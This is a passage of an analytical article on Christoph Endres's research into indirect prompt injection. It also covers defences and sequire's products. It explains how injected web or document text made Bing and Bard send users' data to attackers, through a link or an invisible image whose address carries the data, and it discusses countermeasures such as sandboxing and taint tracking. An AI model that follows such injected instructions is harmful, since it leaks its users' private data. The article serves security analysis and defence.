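The scheme works well for a general audience because it separates mistakes from attacks, and attacks by the user from attacks on the user. However, its levels aren't ordered by harm. A false answer about a medicine can do more damage than injected text that leaks someone's name.

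### Attacks and predictions

Several of Endres's examples show how an attacker can get data out of a conversation. In one, Bing's chatbot helps a user plan a trip and offers a link that seems to be about the landmarks of Paris but sends the user's name to the attacker, as in the 2023 weather test. The attack works only if the user clicks the link.

A variant with an image needs no click. Many chat applications can display an image if the model writes its address. In the injected text, the attacker tells the model to include an invisible image from the attacker's server and to add the secret data to the image's address. When the application displays the answer, it requests the image from that address, which sends the data to the attacker.

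Endres also described a September 2023 attack on Bard, Google's chatbot at the time. The attacker shared a manipulated Google document with the victim. When the victim opened Bard, the document automatically became part of the conversation, and Bard passed data from the victim's Google Workspace account to the attacker.

Under "future scenarios" Endres listed multi-stage injections, networks of hijacked models controlled from an attacker's server, infections that survive in a model's stored notes, instructions hidden in images, and attacks on military applications. But the 2023 group had already tested remote control and reinfection from stored notes on its own application, and Endres cited other people's examples of injection through images.

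His military example was Donovan, a product that the American company Scale AI sells to defence and intelligence users. A system that summarises reports and foreign websites for analysts will read some text written by an adversary, who could try to distort the summary that way without breaking into a military network. How serious this would be depends on which sources the system reads and what it can do without a person's approval.

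CERTAIN announced the DFKI talk with two bolder statements. The first was that people had paid very little attention to attacks on LLMs, or had treated them only as a data protection issue. This was out of date by June 2024, because the BSI's warning and the first OWASP list, both mentioned in the announcement, were almost a year old. Several of Endres's best examples are also data leaks, so data protection covers more of the problem than the announcement suggests.

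The second statement was that it was only a matter of time before the more relevant threats became real. This is harder to judge because the record of incidents is small and probably incomplete.

### Disclosure

In the Zweibrücken slides, Endres says the group told OpenAI, Microsoft and the BSI about the flaw as soon as its suspicions were confirmed, and later told Google. CERTAIN's announcement also mentions extensive discussions with Microsoft, OpenAI and Google.

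On this account, the group published the first version of its paper in February, before the confirmation in spring and before it notified anyone. Endres said this was because the scenarios were still speculative at the time. This is a reasonable defence, because the group had not yet taken over a commercial chatbot and had little to report, but the companies received no advance warning of the general method.

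### Five countermeasures

In his slides, Endres lists five ways to counter indirect prompt injection: "begging", "retraining", "segmenting", a "supervisor LLM", and "sandboxing" or securing the interfaces to other software. The slides give only these labels, but each matches a familiar approach.

"Begging" is Endres's mocking name for instructing the model to ignore any commands in the pages it reads. The developer cannot enforce this request because it is only more text in the same input, and the model may follow the attacker's text instead.

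The developer can retrain the model on examples of injected text until it learns to ignore them. Familiar attacks then fail more often, but no set of examples covers every way to phrase the same command, which can be written in any language or in code.

Segmenting means labeling each part of the input as coming from the developer, the user or an outside source. The labels help only to the extent that the model has been trained to act on them.

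A supervisor LLM is a second model that inspects text before the main model reads it, or inspects the answer before the application acts on it. The supervisor also has to read the suspicious text, so an attacker can include instructions for it. It adds cost and delay, and will sometimes block harmless text.

Sandboxing leaves the model unchanged and restricts what the application allows it to do. An application could refuse to load pictures from unknown servers, which would stop the leak through an invisible picture even if the model had followed the injected text. This would not stop a false summary, because a summarising application has to let the model write summaries.

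### An operating system for language models

Endres's own proposal extends sandboxing. He argued that developers should place a language model inside a kind of "operating system" instead of using it as a single block with privileged access. He wanted to borrow some of the methods that ordinary operating systems such as Windows and Linux use to run programs that may be faulty or hostile.

Endres mentioned rights management, which gives each program access only to certain files and functions. Under the same restriction, an LLM that summarises web pages would have no access to e-mail, so injected text could not make it send any. He also mentioned process separation, which prevents one program from reading or changing another's memory. Similarly, a model that reads a stranger's document could run separately from the one that handles the user's mailbox. His third example was the hypervisor, a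 layer of software that runs several operating systems on one machine and keeps them apart. The LLM equivalent would be a control layer that the model cannot alter.

He also added taint tracking, in which software marks data from untrusted sources and follows where it goes. For example, a user might ask an assistant to read a supplier's e-mail and send a summary to a colleague. The application marks the e-mail as untrusted, along with everything the model takes from it, including any addresses. Before the summary goes out, a conventional program checks where the recipient's address came from. It sends the summary if the user supplied the address, but blocks it or asks the user if the address came from the supplier's e-mail. Because the check doesn't depend on the model's judgement, an attacker can't get around it by manipulating the model.

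This is harder with LLMs than in ordinary software, where developers can follow a value from one operation to the next, because any part of an LLM's input may influence any part of its output. A cautious system would therefore have to mark everything the model writes after reading a single untrusted page as untrusted, and the assistant could then do very little without asking.

Process separation is one way around this. One model plans the task without seeing the page, while a second model, which cannot call functions, reads the page and returns only the requested information. This makes the assistant less flexible, because the first model can't freely change its plan based on what the page contains. The design also protects the assistant's actions better than its answers, because the second model may still return false information.

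Endres described the task as balancing cost, risk and usefulness. In May 2024 he said a solution was "currently in progress". The slides outline the concepts but do not describe a finished system.

### How the claims have held up

Endres concluded in Zweibrücken that language models are "inherently insecure". He gave three reasons: they are very good at carrying out instructions in ordinary language, they don't distinguish instructions from information, and they don't distinguish safe sources from unsafe ones.

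Later work by other security specialists largely supports this. *Wenn der Pentest mitdenkt* ("When the penetration test thinks along"), by the IT company CANCOM, reports the view of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre that LLMs have no hard security boundary between instructions and data. CANCOM itself writes that models do not "reliably" tell the two apart. This wording is more careful than Endres's, and better, since training and labels do have some effect.

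Specialists disagree about how new prompt injection is. *Don't say "Jehova" to an LLM* (2025), by Austria's computer emergency response team, CERT.at, describes it as a new variation in a "never-ending story" of computers mistaking data for code. In *Hype(r) Hype(r)* (2026), a lecture at the University of Erlangen-Nuremberg, Jens Liebchen also told students that the core problem is the same as in older injection attacks. But according to CANCOM, the NCSC considers prompt injection fundamentally different from SQL injection, a classic attack in which someone types a database command into a form field and the database executes it.

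These positions are compatible. Prompt injection has a similar cause to SQL injection, but the usual remedy for SQL injection isn't available. A developer can send the command and the user's entry to a database separately, so the database never treats the entry as a command. An LLM has no such separate channel. This supports Endres's use of the word "inherently", at least for models that process instructions and data together.

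Endres's statement that "there are no effective countermeasures" needs more qualification. Constantin Kirsch (2025), of the German security consultancy HiSolutions, used almost the same words, but about LLM security in general. Both work for firms that sell advice on the problem, so they have an interest in presenting it as serious and unsolved.

The BSI, which does not sell such advice, takes a more moderate view. In its 2025 guide for developers and IT managers, quoted in Security Affairs' *Germany's BSI issues guidelines to counter evasion attacks targeting LLMs*, the BSI writes that measures such as secure prompts and filters "can make attacks more difficult or reduce potential damage".

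Endres is right if an effective measure has to make a model reliably ignore injected text, but wrong if it only has to limit what an attacker can achieve. His own operating system would be pointless if such limits didn't work. Restricting a model's rights was already possible in 2024, and the BSI had recommended it the year before.

A calculation by Julia Masloh, in *Wege zur echten Resilienz* ("Paths to real resilience"), the undated slides of a symposium talk for sequire, helps to explain why partial protection is worth less than it sounds. Masloh takes an agent that succeeds in 7 of 10 runs. If p is the chance of success in one run and k the number of runs, then

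chance of at least one success = 1 − (1 − p)^k

chance of success every time = p^k.

With p = 0.7 and k = 3, the agent has a 97.3 per cent chance of succeeding at least once, but a 34.3 per cent chance of succeeding all three times. The first figure can be used to judge whether the agent can do the task at all, and the second whether a company can rely on it. The calculation assumes that the runs are independent and that the true success rate is exactly 70 per cent, which ten runs can't establish.

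Masloh then applies this to security, where a defence has to hold every time because an attacker needs to succeed only once. Indirect prompt injection gives attackers many attempts with little effort, because a single web page can reach many assistants. If a filter stops 99 per cent of attempts and 1,000 assistants read the page, about ten will still follow the injected text. Such a filter is useful, but it would be unwise to rely on it alone to protect a company's mailboxes.

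Companies have also given models more to do since Endres's talks. Rall, Bauer and colleagues (2025) note that LLMs now routinely carry out complex tasks by themselves and retrieve sensitive company data, and they call indirect prompt injection "a critical and evolving attack vector". This makes Endres's advice to restrict the model's access more important than it was for the search chatbots of 2023.

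### sequire's products and testing work

The firm now offers a platform called sequiSAS. *The immune system for your AI stack*, a copy of the sequiSAS product page on a third-party site, describes the platform as a layer between a customer's language models and the outside world. All requests to the models pass through one gateway, which manages access keys, rules, records and costs. The models can run at OpenAI, Mistral or Microsoft's Azure, or on the customer's own computers. Customers can set their own rules, for example to stop a chatbot from promising discounts or an agent from deleting files. The platform also runs thousands of simulated attacks on the customer's applications and produces records for audits under the EU's AI Act and data protection law.

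Parts of this resemble what Endres proposed in 2024. The gateway is a control layer outside the model, and a rule against deleting files is a form of rights management. But the page does not mention taint tracking or process separation, and it is unclear from the page whether sequiSAS is the solution Endres was working on.

The firm also promises on the page to stop attacks in real time by analysing "intentions" and not only keywords. Such software has to judge the suspicious text, as a supervisor LLM does, and Endres had considered supervisor LLMs ineffective. The page gives no detection or false alarm rates, so readers can't judge from it whether the firm has overcome the weakness.

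Masloh makes a more modest claim than the product page. Masloh argues that no one can eliminate every failure, because LLM applications don't always respond in the same way, and that companies should aim to remain able to act when something goes wrong. This means testing before every change, checking inputs and outputs during operation, and keeping detailed logs so that staff can detect and investigate incidents. Masloh sees the greatest danger in applications that combine confidential data, untrusted content and a way to communicate with the outside. An attacker needs all three to steal data, so a developer can often prevent the theft by removing one.

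The talk also criticizes testing without a plan. An e-mail field in conventional software accepts a limited range of entries, so developers can measure how much of that range they have tested. The same attack on an LLM can be expressed in a thousand ways, so a passed test shows only that the tested inputs were safe that day. Masloh recommends choosing tests based on a threat model, which lists what needs protection, where attackers could get in and which attacks are plausible. This goes further than Endres's general call in Zweibrücken for extensive testing.

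According to Masloh, sequire also co-founded an expert group within the Allianz für Cybersicherheit (Alliance for Cyber Security), the BSI's network for exchange with companies. The group deals with penetration testing of LLMs, including a guide suited to German regulation. Masloh titles this the "BSI LLM Pentesting Standard", but the talk does not show that the BSI has adopted the guide as a standard or that Endres belongs to the group. The talk is also the only source for sequire's role.

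The slides quote one named customer, Frank Boldewin, a security expert at Atruvia, the IT provider of Germany's cooperative banks. He says he worked out Atruvia's next steps towards secure AI together with sequire, but he doesn't specify in the quotation which services Atruvia used. Masloh also repeats the ambiguity over credit for the 2023 discovery, attributing the name "indirect prompt injection" to Greshake, Abdelnabi and colleagues on one slide and to sequire on another.

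### Endres's present position

The evidence that sequire belongs to the N4 software group is still weak. It comes from an unmanaged Sortlist profile, whose street address matches neither Endres's 2024 slides nor Masloh's. On GitHub, N4 lists its locations as Saarbrücken and Leipzig. The shared city makes the connection plausible but does not confirm it.

Endres's position is documented up to June 2024, when CERTAIN described him as managing director of sequire. Masloh's slides do not mention him, but they list only Masloh as a contact, so the omission is weak evidence of whether Endres still held the post. Any later change would appear in the commercial register and in the legal notice that German companies must publish on their websites.
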